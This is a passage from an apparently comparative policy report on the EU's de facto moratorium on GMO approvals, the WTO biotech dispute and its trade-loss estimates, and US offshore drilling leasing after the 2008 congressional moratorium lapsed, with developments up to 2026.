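The governments that wanted a halt therefore recorded how they would act. Europaudvalget's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*, a paper from the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, reproduces two declarations.

Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg signed the stronger one. They asked the Commission for full draft rules on the labelling and traceability of GMOs and products derived from them. Traceability means that each business in the supply chain records where a GM product came from and where it went. Until such rules existed, the five countries said they would take steps to have "any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market suspended".

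Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden signed the other declaration. They promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and said they would not authorise any GMO until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment. Taken literally, this is a harder test than the first declaration's, since no study can prove the absence of every effect. In practice, a government could decide that a favourable scientific opinion was enough. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

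The five countries had enough votes to carry out their threat. The Council then had 87 weighted votes, and a qualified majority required 62, so any group with 26 could block one. France and Italy had ten each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two, for a total of 30.

But the Commission could approve a product alone after a deadlock, so the freeze also depended on it. The Independent reported at the time of the meeting that the Commission had already put new applications on hold, after research suggested that GM crops might endanger a species of butterfly. A spokesman for the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, said the planned declaration would simply describe current practice, because "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products".

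In public, however, Bjerregaard said that the Commission had a "clear legal obligation" to process more than a dozen pending applications (BioWorld). She also wrote to the governments behind the declaration to ask whether they meant to withdraw the applications they had themselves forwarded to Brussels (CORDIS, *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*). She was in a weak position to insist, because the whole Commission had resigned in March over a mismanagement scandal and was only waiting to be replaced.

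### How the EU met the exit condition

The five governments had tied their freeze to the adoption of certain rules rather than to a date. Jürgen Trittin, the German environment minister, thought the revised directive would take at least 18 months (The Irish Times' *EU to bring in moratorium on the approval of new GM foods*), but the full set of rules took almost five years.

To shorten the wait, the Commission adopted an "interim approach" in July 2000. It would write the planned requirements on labelling, traceability and monitoring into each new approval before the laws were ready. This offered the five member states most of what they had asked for, but they refused it. They wanted the actual laws, and they now also asked for rules on environmental liability, meaning who pays if a GMO does damage (BioWorld). Their 1999 declaration had not mentioned liability.

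The revised release directive, 2001/18, was the first of the laws. It tightened risk assessment and monitoring, set up a public register, and began to phase out the antibiotic-resistance genes that developers used as markers. Just Food reported that the directive had opened the way for an end to the freeze. It became applicable on 17 October 2002, but that same day the environment ministers refused to reconsider the moratorium, having failed to agree on the labelling and traceability law (Friends of the Earth release in GMWatch's *EU member states refuse to reconsider the moratorium*, 2002). Luxembourg's minister, Charles Goerens, said the moratorium would stay until traceability, labelling and liability were all dealt with (CropChoice, *European Union remains GM-free*, 2002).

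Margot Wallström, by then the environment commissioner, said that day that she had "stopped guessing" when the freeze would end, and that some states would "try to move the goal posts". She was right about liability. But on labelling and traceability, the five states were only holding to their declaration. It had asked for rules on products derived from GMOs as well as on GMOs themselves, and the new directive covered only the organisms.

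Two regulations filled that gap in September 2003. Regulation 1829/2003 lets a company make a single application to cover both food and feed uses of a GMO, and requires a label on any food or feed that contains a GMO or is produced from one. Oil from GM maize needs a label even if it contains no modified DNA. Regulation 1830/2003 requires businesses to keep and pass on information about GM products at every stage of the supply chain. Tiberghien and Papic call these the strictest labelling and traceability rules in the world. A report on the European Parliament's vote for the regulations, carried by Our World Is Not For Sale, warned that they might provoke a new trade dispute even as they defused the old one.

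Both regulations applied from 18 April 2004. The EU also adopted a general directive on environmental liability that month. National governments had until 2007 to put it into effect, but the Commission resumed approvals without waiting for them.

### The first new approval

The freeze ended with the approval of Bt11 sweet maize, which makes its own insecticide. Novartis had applied for the approval, but by the time it was granted, the company had moved its seed business into a new firm, Syngenta. The dates in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004) show how long each stage of the approval took.

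Novartis applied to the Dutch authorities in February 1999 for approval of its genetically modified sweet maize. They took 15 months to conclude that it was as safe as ordinary sweet maize. The Commission sent their report to the other governments in June 2000. Some objected within the 60 days allowed, so in December the Commission asked the EU's Scientific Committee on Food for an opinion. In April 2002 that committee also found the maize safe.

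Almost 20 months then passed before the Commission asked the member states to vote. It was waiting for the labelling and traceability rules, which were published in October 2003. Some of the earlier delay could have been ordinary caution, but by this stage the scientific work was complete. The Commission also had the legal power it needed, since it eventually approved Bt11 under the 1997 novel foods law, which was in force throughout.

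The Commission put its draft to the committee of national representatives on 8 December 2003. Scott's *No lifting of Euro GM ban yet* reported a six-to-six split with three abstentions. On 4 February 2004 the Commission sent the proposal to the Council, which had three months to act. The agriculture ministers voted on 26 April and divided almost the same way, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004). The table also shows each group's weighted votes. Either approving or rejecting the product required 62.

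| | In favour | Abstaining | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 8 December 2003 | Finland, Ireland, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, UK (33 votes) | Belgium, Germany, Italy (25) | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal (29) |
| Council, 26 April 2004 | Finland, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden, UK (35 votes) | Belgium, Germany, Spain (23) | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal (29) |

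Neither side came close to the 62 votes it needed. When the three months ran out, the decision passed to the Commission, which approved Bt11 for ten years on 19 May 2004, by consensus among the commissioners.

It was an easy product to start with. The approval covered imports of fresh and canned sweet corn for people to eat. It did not allow farmers to grow Bt11 in Europe, for which an application was still pending. Grain from the same maize line had been legal to import since 1998, and food companies already used it in oil, flour, snacks and soft drinks.

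### The Commission's motives

The Commission had planned since January to adopt the Bt11 decision itself if the ministers in the Council failed to act within three months. Its president, Romano Prodi, and six other commissioners had proposed this in a communication reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Commission Pushes for GMO Green Light* (2004).

One reason for resuming approvals was legal consistency. The EU had promised a working approval system and now had the laws for it, so it had to show that the system worked. Companies were also waiting on 22 applications under the new directive and nine under the novel foods law, although none of them had sued. The commissioners also wrote of an "exodus of researchers" and a rapid decline in field research. Figures in Tiberghien and Papic support the second claim, showing that field trials in the EU fell from 238 in 1999 to 56 in 2002. The freeze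 did not forbid trials, but a company has little reason to test a crop in Europe if it can't expect to sell it there.

The remaining reason was the complaint at the World Trade Organization, where a panel had been in place since August 2003. The complaint challenged European inaction, not European law, and the commissioners thought it essential for the EU's defence to show procedures "operating as intended". On the day of the approval, health commissioner David Byrne said the decision would help in the case. Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004) adds that the Commission considered the freeze legally indefensible. Byrne said he was "not a proponent of GM products" but of strict adherence to European and international law.

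The Commission had tried to restart approvals in July 2000, almost three years before the United States and its partners filed their complaint, so the idea did not come from the complaint. The complaint may help to explain why the Commission overrode the opposition in 2004 after backing down in 2000. But the labelling and traceability laws were also new in 2004, and the Commission could now cite them in answer to its critics. Byrne did so at once, pointing out that the member states had voted for those laws themselves.

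The Commission had much more freedom over when to approve Bt11 than over whether to approve it. Its press release described the decision as "required" once the Council had failed to act. Tiberghien and Papic disagree, citing an earlier commitment by the Commission that in sensitive sectors it would not go against "any predominant position" in the Council. But the Council had no predominant position on Bt11, since six states were on each side and those in favour had slightly more votes. The Commission could have called the first vote in mid-2002, but it chose to wait until the new rules were in place.

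Opponents attacked the result as undemocratic. DW's *Europe Lifts GM Food Ban Despite Public Opposition* (2004) reported that the Commission had defied public opinion, and the Greens in the European Parliament complained that officials were making a decision that elected ministers would not make. The Commission rejected this criticism, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission rejects Greens' criticism of 'undemocratic' GM authorisations* (2004). It had followed rules that the governments had written, and a large enough group of them could have rejected the product. Still, the freeze ended without the support of a majority of governments.

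### Whether it was a moratorium

The EU never admitted that it had a moratorium, and its officials spoke about it ambiguously. The political scientists Lieberman and Gray called their article, *The so-called 'moratorium' on the licensing of new genetically modified (GM) products* (2006), "a study in ambiguity". Trittin told reporters in June 1999 that the halt would be "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that" (Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999)). In May 2003 Pascal Lamy, the trade commissioner, referred to a "so-called 'moratorium'" and said that the EU was processing applications. The day before, Byrne had said that by the time a WTO panel met, "the moratorium will be history". The Office of the United States Trade Representative quoted the two statements side by side in *The EU Moratorium on Agricultural Biotech Products* (2003).

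The denial had some basis. No institution had adopted a ban, and applications such as Bt11's did move through the early stages. Some products also reached the market during the freeze, including two cottonseed oils that the Commission cited in its defence. The United States replied that these oils contained no GMOs and had entered by simple notification. That reply seems right, because the dispute was about full approvals, and the EU granted none for more than five years.

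The EU also had a practical reason to avoid the word "moratorium". Its own lawyers had said in 1999 that a moratorium was not legally possible, so admitting to one would have meant admitting that the EU had broken its own law. The EU "categorically denied" to the WTO panel that a moratorium existed (WTO (2006)). The panel found that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003, and that the five governments, the Commission or both had kept it going (InforMEA). The end date is when the WTO set up the panel and does not mark any change in Brussels.

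CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal* (2006) reports that in February 2006 the Commission was still calling the claim that "there is a moratorium" self-evidently untrue. The Commission was right that no moratorium was in place at that point, because approvals had resumed.

### The governments that kept voting no

The five governments had promised to block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. Those rules were in force when ministers voted on Bt11 in April 2004, but four of the five still voted against it, and only Italy voted in favour. The new rules seem to have mattered to some of the seven more cautious governments. Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden had all wanted better labelling in the 1990s, and they now regularly voted for approvals.

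Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg never dropped their opposition in the votes that Tiberghien and Papic tracked up to the spring of 2006. Italy soon rejoined them. France moved the other way and by then voted mostly in favour. Among the ten countries that had joined the EU in the meantime, Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta opposed every approval. None of the 18 votes in the committee or the Council since December 2003 had produced a qualified majority for either side, so the Commission went on deciding alone.

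The ministers did agree to keep the national bans. In June 2005 the Commission asked them to lift eight restrictions in Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg, and they rejected all eight proposals (Times Higher Education's *GMOs*). Rejecting a proposal required a qualified majority, so some governments that were willing to approve GM products must also have voted to let other countries keep their bans.

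## What the WTO case decided and how much it changed

The World Trade Organization case also covered the national bans that ministers protected in June 2005. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained in May 2003 about both the bans and the freeze on new approvals, and a WTO panel decided most of the case in their favour in September 2006. By then the Commission had been approving GM products again for more than two years, so the ruling cannot have ended the freeze, although the complaint may have helped to end it.

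### How a complaint becomes economic pressure

The WTO cannot repeal a law or fine a government. Its rulings have economic force because a country that wins a case may eventually raise tariffs on the loser's exports. Getting that far takes several steps:

1. The complaining government requests consultations with the other side.
2. If the talks fail, it asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits, to set up a panel. The other side can block the first request but not the second.
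3. The panel hears both sides and issues a report. The Dispute Settlement Body adopts it within 60 days unless one side appeals.
4. Within 30 days of the adoption, the loser states whether it will comply. If it cannot do so at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time".
5. A loser that misses this deadline has to negotiate compensation. EuropaBio, the European biotechnology industry's association, gave lower tariffs on other goods from the complaining countries as an example.
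6. If the two sides cannot agree, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs. The loser can contest the amount before an arbitrator, because the retaliation must be equivalent to the trade that the breach cost the winner.

The winner chooses which goods to tax, which gives the exporters of those goods a reason to press their own government to comply. This pressure does not always succeed. The EU kept its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle even after the United States and Canada imposed sanctions. Most observers expected the GMO dispute to end the same way, according to Young's *Of Executive Preferences and Societal Constraints* (2011). The study draws on more than twenty interviews with officials and lobbyists on both sides.

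A government that loses before a WTO panel can now stop the process by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no members. The EU told other WTO members in April 2026 that since 11 December 2019 the organisation had not guaranteed a binding ruling with a right of appeal (EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting of 21 April* (2026)). This problem did not affect the GMO case, because neither side appealed.

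### A narrow complaint

The United States and Canada requested consultations on 13 May 2003, and Argentina did so the next day. On 29 August the Dispute Settlement Body set up a single panel for all three complaints, according to the chronology in the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

American farm groups, biotechnology companies and leading members of Congress objected to the role of politics in the EU's approval system, and most observers expected the United States to challenge the system itself. But it complained only that the EU was not applying its own procedures and that six member states had banned approved products. It did not challenge the labelling and traceability rules. Young gives several reasons why the complaint was so narrow. American officials thought the EU's procedures, if applied, complied with WTO rules, and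 they wanted a case they could win. They also did not want to set a precedent that might later bind US regulators. The administration seems to have worried about relations with Europe, since it held the complaint back until the main military operations in Iraq were over.

The narrow complaint made it much easier for the EU to comply. Because the ruling was against delay, the Commission only had to use powers it already had. A ruling against the approval system would have required new legislation, passed by a qualified majority in the Council and a majority in the European Parliament.

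The United States also told the panel that the freeze had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict GM products and research, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Some governments were reluctant even to import GM varieties that the EU had not approved, because they feared this would close the European market to their own exports.

The panel was supposed to finish within six months of its members' appointment in March 2004, but it took two and a half years. The parties repeatedly asked for more time, and the panel consulted scientific experts. The EU faced no trade penalty during that time.

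### What the panel decided

The case depended mainly on the WTO's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. The agreement requires governments to complete approval procedures without undue delay and to base any restriction of a product on health grounds on a risk assessment. The panel issued its reports on 29 September 2006.

| What the complaint challenged | Finding | Provisions breached |
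|---|---|---|
| The general moratorium, June 1999 to August 2003 | It led to undue delay in completing approvals | Annex C(1)(a), first clause, and Article 8 |
| The handling of 27 individual applications | Undue delay in 24 of them | The same |
| National bans in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg | None rested on a proper risk assessment | Articles 5.1 and 2.2 |

The panel called the moratorium general because it applied to every application pending in August 2003. The panel did not ask whether the moratorium was based on a risk assessment. According to a WTO summary of the case, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel saw the EU's decision to delay its final decisions as a choice about procedure rather than a way to achieve a particular level of health protection. The moratorium was therefore not itself an "SPS measure", so the duty to assess risks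 did not apply to it.

Sungjoon Cho, a law professor, questions this reasoning in *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, written for the American Society of International Law. The panel treated the EU's approval law as an SPS measure, and the moratorium was arguably only a way of applying that law. Cho suggests that the panel's approach let it avoid the harder question of whether the moratorium had a scientific basis. On the other hand, governments assess risks in order to decide about a product, and the moratorium was a delay in making those decisions.

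Argentina lost part of its case because of this distinction. It had not argued that the general moratorium caused undue delay, so the panel did not uphold its complaint on that point (Disdier and Fontagné 2009, *Trade Impact of European Measures on GMOs Condemned by the WTO Panel*).

The panel did hold the national bans to the duty to assess risks. The SPS Agreement lets a government act provisionally when there is too little evidence for a risk assessment. The panel found this exception did not apply, because there was enough evidence to assess these products and the EU's own scientific committees had already done so.

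The EU also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before the science is certain, and the Biosafety Protocol, a treaty that contains a version of the principle. The panel held that it did not have to take the protocol into account because none of the three complainants was a party to it. It also declined to decide whether the principle belonged to general international law. In its reports, WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the panel wrote that it was prudent not to try to resolve the legal debate, which was still unsettled.

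The panel did not rule on whether GM products are safe. *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, from the advocacy group Third World Network, points out that the panel also did not decide whether they are "like" conventional products, which would have mattered for a claim of discrimination.

Lieberman and Gray (2008), in *The World Trade Organization's Report on the EU's Moratorium on Biotech Products*, describe the result as a win on a single narrow point of procedure. This is a fair description of the finding on the moratorium, but the finding against the national bans went further because it concerned their scientific basis.

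The EU argued that the panel should not rule on the moratorium if it had ended after August 2003. The panel noted that the EU had approved two products in 2004, but held that it could rule even on a measure that had ended since the case began. The interim version of its report made no recommendation about the moratorium. At the complainants' request, the final version recommended that the EU bring the moratorium into line with WTO rules "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. The panel reasoned that the EU might impose it again. Cho objects that the same could be said of almost any withdrawn measure. The EU said the recommendations would have no practical effect because it had already resumed approvals.

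### How much trade the complainants lost

A freeze on new approvals could also block exports of crops that the EU had already approved. American farmers grew approved and unapproved varieties of maize side by side, and grain handlers had difficulty keeping them apart. USTR's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006) said that the moratorium effectively prohibited most US exports of maize and maize products to Europe. It did not block soybean exports, because the only GM soybean that farmers grew commercially already had EU approval.

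Disdier and Fontagné estimated the losses with a gravity equation, a statistical model that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. They used data for 1994 to 2005 on maize, oilseed rape, cotton seed and the maize by-products that farmers feed to animals. Separate terms for every exporter and every importer in every year allowed for changes such as a bad harvest or a fall in a country's overall demand. In simplified form, the model is

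exports = exp(exporter, importer, product and distance terms + δ × restriction).

The restriction variable equals 1 when a European restriction applied to that product from that complainant in that year, and 0 otherwise. If δ is negative, exp(δ) is the share of trade that survived the restriction. The loss is then

loss = actual exports ÷ exp(δ) − actual exports.

For US maize other than seed, the estimate of δ was −3.44, so exports were 3.2 percent of what they would otherwise have been. The published loss of $380 million a year from the EU-level measures implies actual exports of about $12.6 million a year. The next table adds the losses from the German, Italian and Greek bans and shows yearly averages for 2003 to 2005.

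| Lost exports to the EU, $ million a year | United States | Canada | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize seed | 501 | 71 | 3 |
| Other maize | 407 | 104 | 14 |
| Oilseed rape | 267 | 35 | none |
| Cotton seed | 382 | none | 36 |
| Maize by-products for feed | 412 | 140 | none |
| Total | 1,968 | 350 | 52 |
| Total as a share of the country's exports of these products | 26.4% | 28.1% | 3.7% |

Maize and maize seed account for $908 million of the American total. Argentina lost little because it let its farmers grow only GM crops that its main trading partners had already approved.

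These totals are rough because the method multiplies very small trade flows by very large factors. For US oilseed rape, δ was −7.59, so the estimated loss of $267 million comes from actual exports of about $135,000 a year. For US maize other than seed, changing δ by one standard error in either direction moves the loss from $380 million to about $250 million or $570 million.

The model's estimate of the losses from the restrictions may also include some that European consumers caused. Disdier and Fontagné argue that it does not, because GM crops first reached Europe in 1996, before the restrictions began, so any rejection by consumers should already show in that year's trade. But opposition in Europe kept growing in the late 1990s, and the importer terms would not capture a growing dislike of American maize in particular.

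These figures also do not measure the exporters' net losses. Disdier and Fontagné cite research by Smyth and colleagues, who found that sellers of Canadian oilseed rape and American maize soon found buyers elsewhere. But a WTO arbitrator would have considered the trade lost in the EU, so an estimate of nearly $2 billion a year was a plausible starting point for an American claim.

The size of the European market probably influenced the decision to sue. New Zealand also had a moratorium until October 2003, and the same model suggests that it cut the three countries' oilseed rape exports there by 99 percent, but the three countries did not include that moratorium in their case.

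### The settlements and the unfinished US claim

The EU announced in December 2006 that it would comply but needed time. All three complainants eventually agreed to a deadline of 11 January 2008. Six days after it passed, the United States asked for permission to retaliate. The EU objected to the proposed level of sanctions, which sent the dispute over the level to arbitration, and both sides then asked the arbitrator to suspend work. They had agreed on this sequence in advance to preserve the American claim while they continued to negotiate (WTO (2008)). The arbitrator stopped work on 18 February and never set an amount.

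Canada and Argentina kept extending the deadline instead. Canada settled in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010. Young attributes both settlements to the EU's renewed approvals and to the Commission's pressure on member states to lift their bans, though that pressure had mostly failed.

The United States neither settled nor retaliated. Its trade office had begun consulting on which European goods to sanction, but had not published a list by March 2010. By then, according to Young, the new approvals had made it harder to prove that the EU was defying the ruling. American farm groups were also pressing less hard, because China was buying more soybeans and Europe mattered less to them. In December 2010 the EU counted 34 authorisations since the WTO had set up the panel, but the US government, still dissatisfied, replied that there had been none since August (WTO (2010)).

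The case is still open. USTR lists it as pending, and the EU presented the 210th addendum to its status report on 24 July 2026 (EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026)). In April the EU had reported six new or renewed authorisations from February and March. As with Bt11 in 2004, the Commission adopted each one alone after two votes failed to produce a qualified majority.

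### Whether the case ended the freeze

USTR wrote in 2006 that the EU had made its recent approvals "after, and perhaps in response to" the American complaint. The dates are compatible with that. The Commission put Bt11 sweet maize to a first vote a little over three months after the WTO set up the panel. It approved the maize four weeks after the United States filed its first full submission and two weeks before the first hearing. The commissioners had also cited the case as a reason to resume approvals.

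But internal reform explains the same dates at least as well. In January 2001, more than two years before the complaint, a US official and a Commission official both told Young that the Commission had promised the United States it would resume approvals once its new rules were in place. The first vote on Bt11 came within about two months of the rules being published, so the Commission could hardly have moved much faster, with or without a lawsuit.

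Trade pressure may still have mattered, because the Commission made the promise to a government whose companies had been complaining about European approvals since 1995. If the WTO complaint made a difference in 2004, it probably made the commissioners more willing to override the kind of opposition they had given in to in 2000.

Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, who wrote *When Cooperation Fails*, a book on the dispute, take a similar view in *The Interaction of International and Domestic Law* (2010), a summary for the international law blog Opinio Juris. They write that international developments "somewhat empowered" the Commission and biotech companies to resume approvals and to challenge the national bans. The Commission already wanted to comply, and WTO law gave it an argument against reluctant governments. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* adds that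 WTO rules lent legitimacy to biotechnology supporters' claim that science could identify the risks of GMOs.

The ruling may have done more to speed up approvals than the complaint did to restart them. Young counts two approvals for food and feed in 2004, one each in 2005 and 2006, six in 2007, four in 2008 and five in 2009. After the ruling, the Commission's trade department, under Peter Mandelson, pressed colleagues to process applications faster, especially for the varieties that mattered to the complainants. Pollack and Shaffer likewise write in *An Initial Response* (Opinio Juris, 2010) that the Commission concentrated on a few products economically important to American and Canadian farmers.

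The increase may have had other causes too. By 2007, European livestock farmers were struggling to find enough approved feed, and they and the feed industry began to lobby for faster approvals of some of the same varieties. Applications made under the 2003 rules would also have been reaching the end of their safety assessments around then. It is unclear how much of the increase would have happened without the ruling.

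The governments did not change their minds. Young found that none of the 23 committee votes on food and feed approvals between 2004 and 2009 came close to a qualified majority, and that citing the WTO ruling did little to persuade ministers. European exporters were not lobbying for compliance to avoid sanctions either, although the usual account of trade retaliation predicts that they would.

The lawsuit may even have hardened opposition. Pollack and Shaffer argue that binding trade law and voluntary international standards can work against each other and prolong a deadlock. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, became intensely politicised as each side tried to export its own rules. Pollack and Shaffer saw few signs that the American and European systems were converging. National bans also spread after the complaint. Hungary banned growing an insect-resistant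 maize called MON810 in 2005, as did France in 2008 and Germany and Luxembourg in 2009. Lieberman and Gray ask whether the United States should have brought a formal challenge at all.

However, the evidence that the lawsuit turned governments against GMOs is weak. The first national bans date from 1997, six years before the complaint, and ministers defended later bans by citing doubts about the environmental risk assessments. France even began to vote for most approvals while the case was under way. The lawsuit may have made the international talks more bitter, but there is little sign that it led governments to vote against the products the exporters wanted to sell.

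The ruling's effect depended heavily on who had the power to carry it out. The WTO ruled against the national bans as well as the slow approvals, but a qualified majority of EU ministers could stop the Commission from lifting a ban. In December 2006, a month after the WTO adopted the ruling, 21 of the 25 governments voted to let Austria keep its bans on two GM maize varieties. The Commission then proposed lifting only the bans on sale and use, leaving the bans on cultivation in place. Fifteen governments voted against this, four voted in favour and eight abstained, so the opponents fell short of a qualified majority. That allowed the Commission to decide alone, and in May 2008 it told Austria to lift the bans on sale, which Austria did.

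## What was drilled, approved and planted after the moratoria ended

By late 2026, eighteen years after the US ban lapsed, no company had bought a new federal lease off the Atlantic or Pacific coast. The European Commission has approved dozens of GM crops for import, mostly to feed animals, but European farmers grow only one, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. In most of the EU, as in Austria after 2008, traders may now sell GM crops but farmers may not plant them.

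### The US coasts after 2008

Democrats won the presidency and larger majorities in Congress in November 2008 and could have restored the rider. But the spending law of 11 March 2009 also left it out, as Hagerty records, and Congress has not revived it for either coast. One reason may be that most voters still favoured offshore drilling after gasoline became cheap.

The new administration could also keep the coasts closed without a ban. Interior normally holds only the sales listed in its five-year programme, and a new programme usually takes two or three years to prepare. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department can cancel a listed sale but generally cannot add one without starting the process again. A secretary can therefore close an area quickly but needs much of a presidential term to open one.

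The Bush administration had tried to shorten the wait. *Past 5-Year Program Information*, from BOEMRE, the agency that then ran offshore leasing, explains that Interior started work on a new programme in August 2008, well ahead of schedule, because oil prices had risen so fast. Interior published a first draft on 16 January 2009, four days before Bush left office. By the time Ken Salazar took over as Obama's Interior secretary, oil had fallen to less than half its peak price. In February he extended the public comment period by six months.

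Obama's plan, announced on 31 March 2010, would have used some of the reopened water. The Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Announces Comprehensive Strategy for Offshore Oil and Gas Development* (2010) lists a lease sale 50 miles off Virginia by 2012 and seismic surveys, which map the rock with sound waves, in the mid- and south Atlantic. It proposes nothing off California, Oregon, Washington or the north Atlantic states. The Virginia sale depended on interest from oil companies, environmental safety and the needs of military training. The Press Herald's *Eastern Gulf Atlantic coast will stay closed to drilling* (2010) reports that the plan was widely seen as a concession to lawmakers from oil states, whose support Obama wanted for climate legislation.

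Three weeks later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the spill that turned many Americans against coastal drilling. On 1 December Salazar dropped the Atlantic and the eastern Gulf from leasing plans through 2017. He explained in the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Announces Revised OCS Leasing Program* (2010) that his staff had to focus on stricter safety rules and on areas that already had active leases.

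The House Natural Resources Committee (2010) complained in a briefing that the entire Pacific, the entire Atlantic and the eastern Gulf were now closed, as they had been under the congressional moratorium. That was a fair description of the areas closed, but the legal barrier was weaker because only a departmental plan now closed the two coasts, and any later secretary could start work on a different one.

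The closure affected the oil industry less than the size of the closed area would suggest. The Interior Department's proposal for 2012 to 2017 covered six areas, all with active leases, that held more than 75 percent of the undiscovered recoverable oil and gas on the federal seabed, according to the department's *Secretary Salazar Announces 2012-2017 Offshore Oil and Gas Development Program* (2011). Shale drilling on land also helped raise US crude output from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, which made unexplored waters off coasts where people opposed drilling less attractive.

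Later administrations drew up very different programmes, but none led to a sale off either coast.

| Programme or draft | Sales planned | Atlantic | Pacific | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2012–2017 | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| Obama, 2017–2022 | 11 | 0 | 0 | Adopted; Interior held 8 sales before it expired |
| Trump, 2018 draft | 47 | 9 | 7 | Never adopted |
| Biden, 2024–2029 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
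| Trump, 2025 draft for 2026–2031 | 34 | 0 | 6 | First of three drafts |

A January 2015 draft of Obama's second programme listed one sale in the Atlantic, but the final version left it out, along with two sales off Alaska (Congressional Research Service (2017)). The Interior Department's reasons included the weak oil market, opposition from many coastal communities, and conflicts with military and commercial use of the water.

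Trump's 2018 draft was the most ambitious on the list, with 47 sales (Congressional Research Service). Within a week of its publication, his Interior secretary promised Florida's Republican governor that the state would be exempt. In September 2020, weeks before the presidential election, Trump withdrew the eastern Gulf and waters off Florida, Georgia and the Carolinas from leasing until June 2032. The withdrawal took effect in July 2022, when the Gulf of Mexico Energy Security Act's closure of the eastern Gulf expired, so that area never opened.

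Biden withdrew most of the US coastline from new offshore drilling in January 2025, and Trump revoked the order within hours of his inauguration. Offshore Engineer's *US Court Rejects Challenge to Trump's Offshore Drilling Expansion* (2026) notes that Biden's ban was considered mostly symbolic, because it spared existing drilling and mainly covered areas without important prospects. Environmental groups sued over the revocation, but in August 2026 Judge Sharon Gleason dismissed their suit as premature because no drilling was imminent. She did not decide whether a president may undo a predecessor's withdrawal. She had ruled in 2019 that a president may not, but an appeals court set that judgment aside after Biden restored the earlier withdrawals.

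The current draft proposes six sales off California, two in the eastern Gulf and none in the Atlantic. The eastern Gulf sales, planned for 2029 and 2030, are inside the area that Trump had closed until 2032, so he would have to change his order first (Congressional Research Service). Republican officials in Florida objected sharply (WorkBoat, *Florida Republicans push back on Trump administration offshore lease plan*). Interior wanted to finish the programme by October 2026 (gCaptain, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*), but in August Californian officials were still preparing for the next round of proposals (Monterey County NOW, *Panetta, local officials prepare for next round of offshore oil and gas*).

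The first two California sales would take place in 2027. In January 2026 BOEM, the bureau that now runs offshore leasing, asked companies which tracts interested them and said the request was not a decision to lease.

### The oil disruption of 2026

The war with Iran disrupted oil supplies in 2026, providing a natural test of whether another energy shock would open the coasts to drilling. It has not led to a lease sale there. The war also cannot explain the new leasing plan, which Interior published in November 2025, or the increase in Gulf auctions, because a July 2025 law already required two a year through 2040.

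The clearest federal action of 2026 concerned oil that companies could already reach. A pipeline system near Santa Barbara had been idle since 2015, when it ruptured and fouled beaches as far away as Los Angeles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump administration ratchets up its fight to get more oil flowing* (2026) reports that Trump officials helped a Texas company, Sable Offshore, restart it. *Trump expands federal power over energy production as Sable pipeline fight continues* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that they invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, and that Trump widened the Interior Department's powers under the act in September. A federal judge had ruled in August that Sable could keep pumping under an emergency order (Green (2026), *Judge Confirms Federal Oversight of Sable Pipeline in Santa Barbara County*).

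The platforms that feed this pipeline stand on leases older than the rider, so they did not depend on its lapse in 2008. It is hard to say how much the disruption influenced these steps. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so he had chosen the general policy well before the war.

Oil companies did not rush to buy new leases either. A Gulf auction in August 2026 drew 69 bids from 12 companies, on less than 1 percent of the acreage offered, according to *Third Trump Gulf of America offshore oil and gas lease auction* (Patteson, 2026). This is only weak evidence of their interest in Pacific leases, because Gulf bidders know there will be another sale within months. But the Gulf has pipelines, known fields and friendly state governments. Off California, a company would face a state that has sold no new offshore leases since a catastrophic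 spill in 1969, and a coastal commission with a say over federal projects. The administration is reviewing the commission's programme, and environmental groups fear it will try to take that power away. Even if it succeeds, a tract sold in 2027 would probably produce nothing until well into the 2030s.

Neither coast has had an offshore lease sale since the moratorium ended, so the reopened waters there will add nothing to the output that EIA once projected for 2030.

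### What the EU imports and what it grows

A company needs one permission to sell a GM crop in the EU as food or feed and another to let farmers plant it. The Commission has granted food and feed permissions freely. In April 2015, 58 GMOs were authorised for these uses, covering maize, soya, cotton, oilseed rape and sugar beet, and the Commission added ten more on a single day that month. It has continued to approve new ones since.

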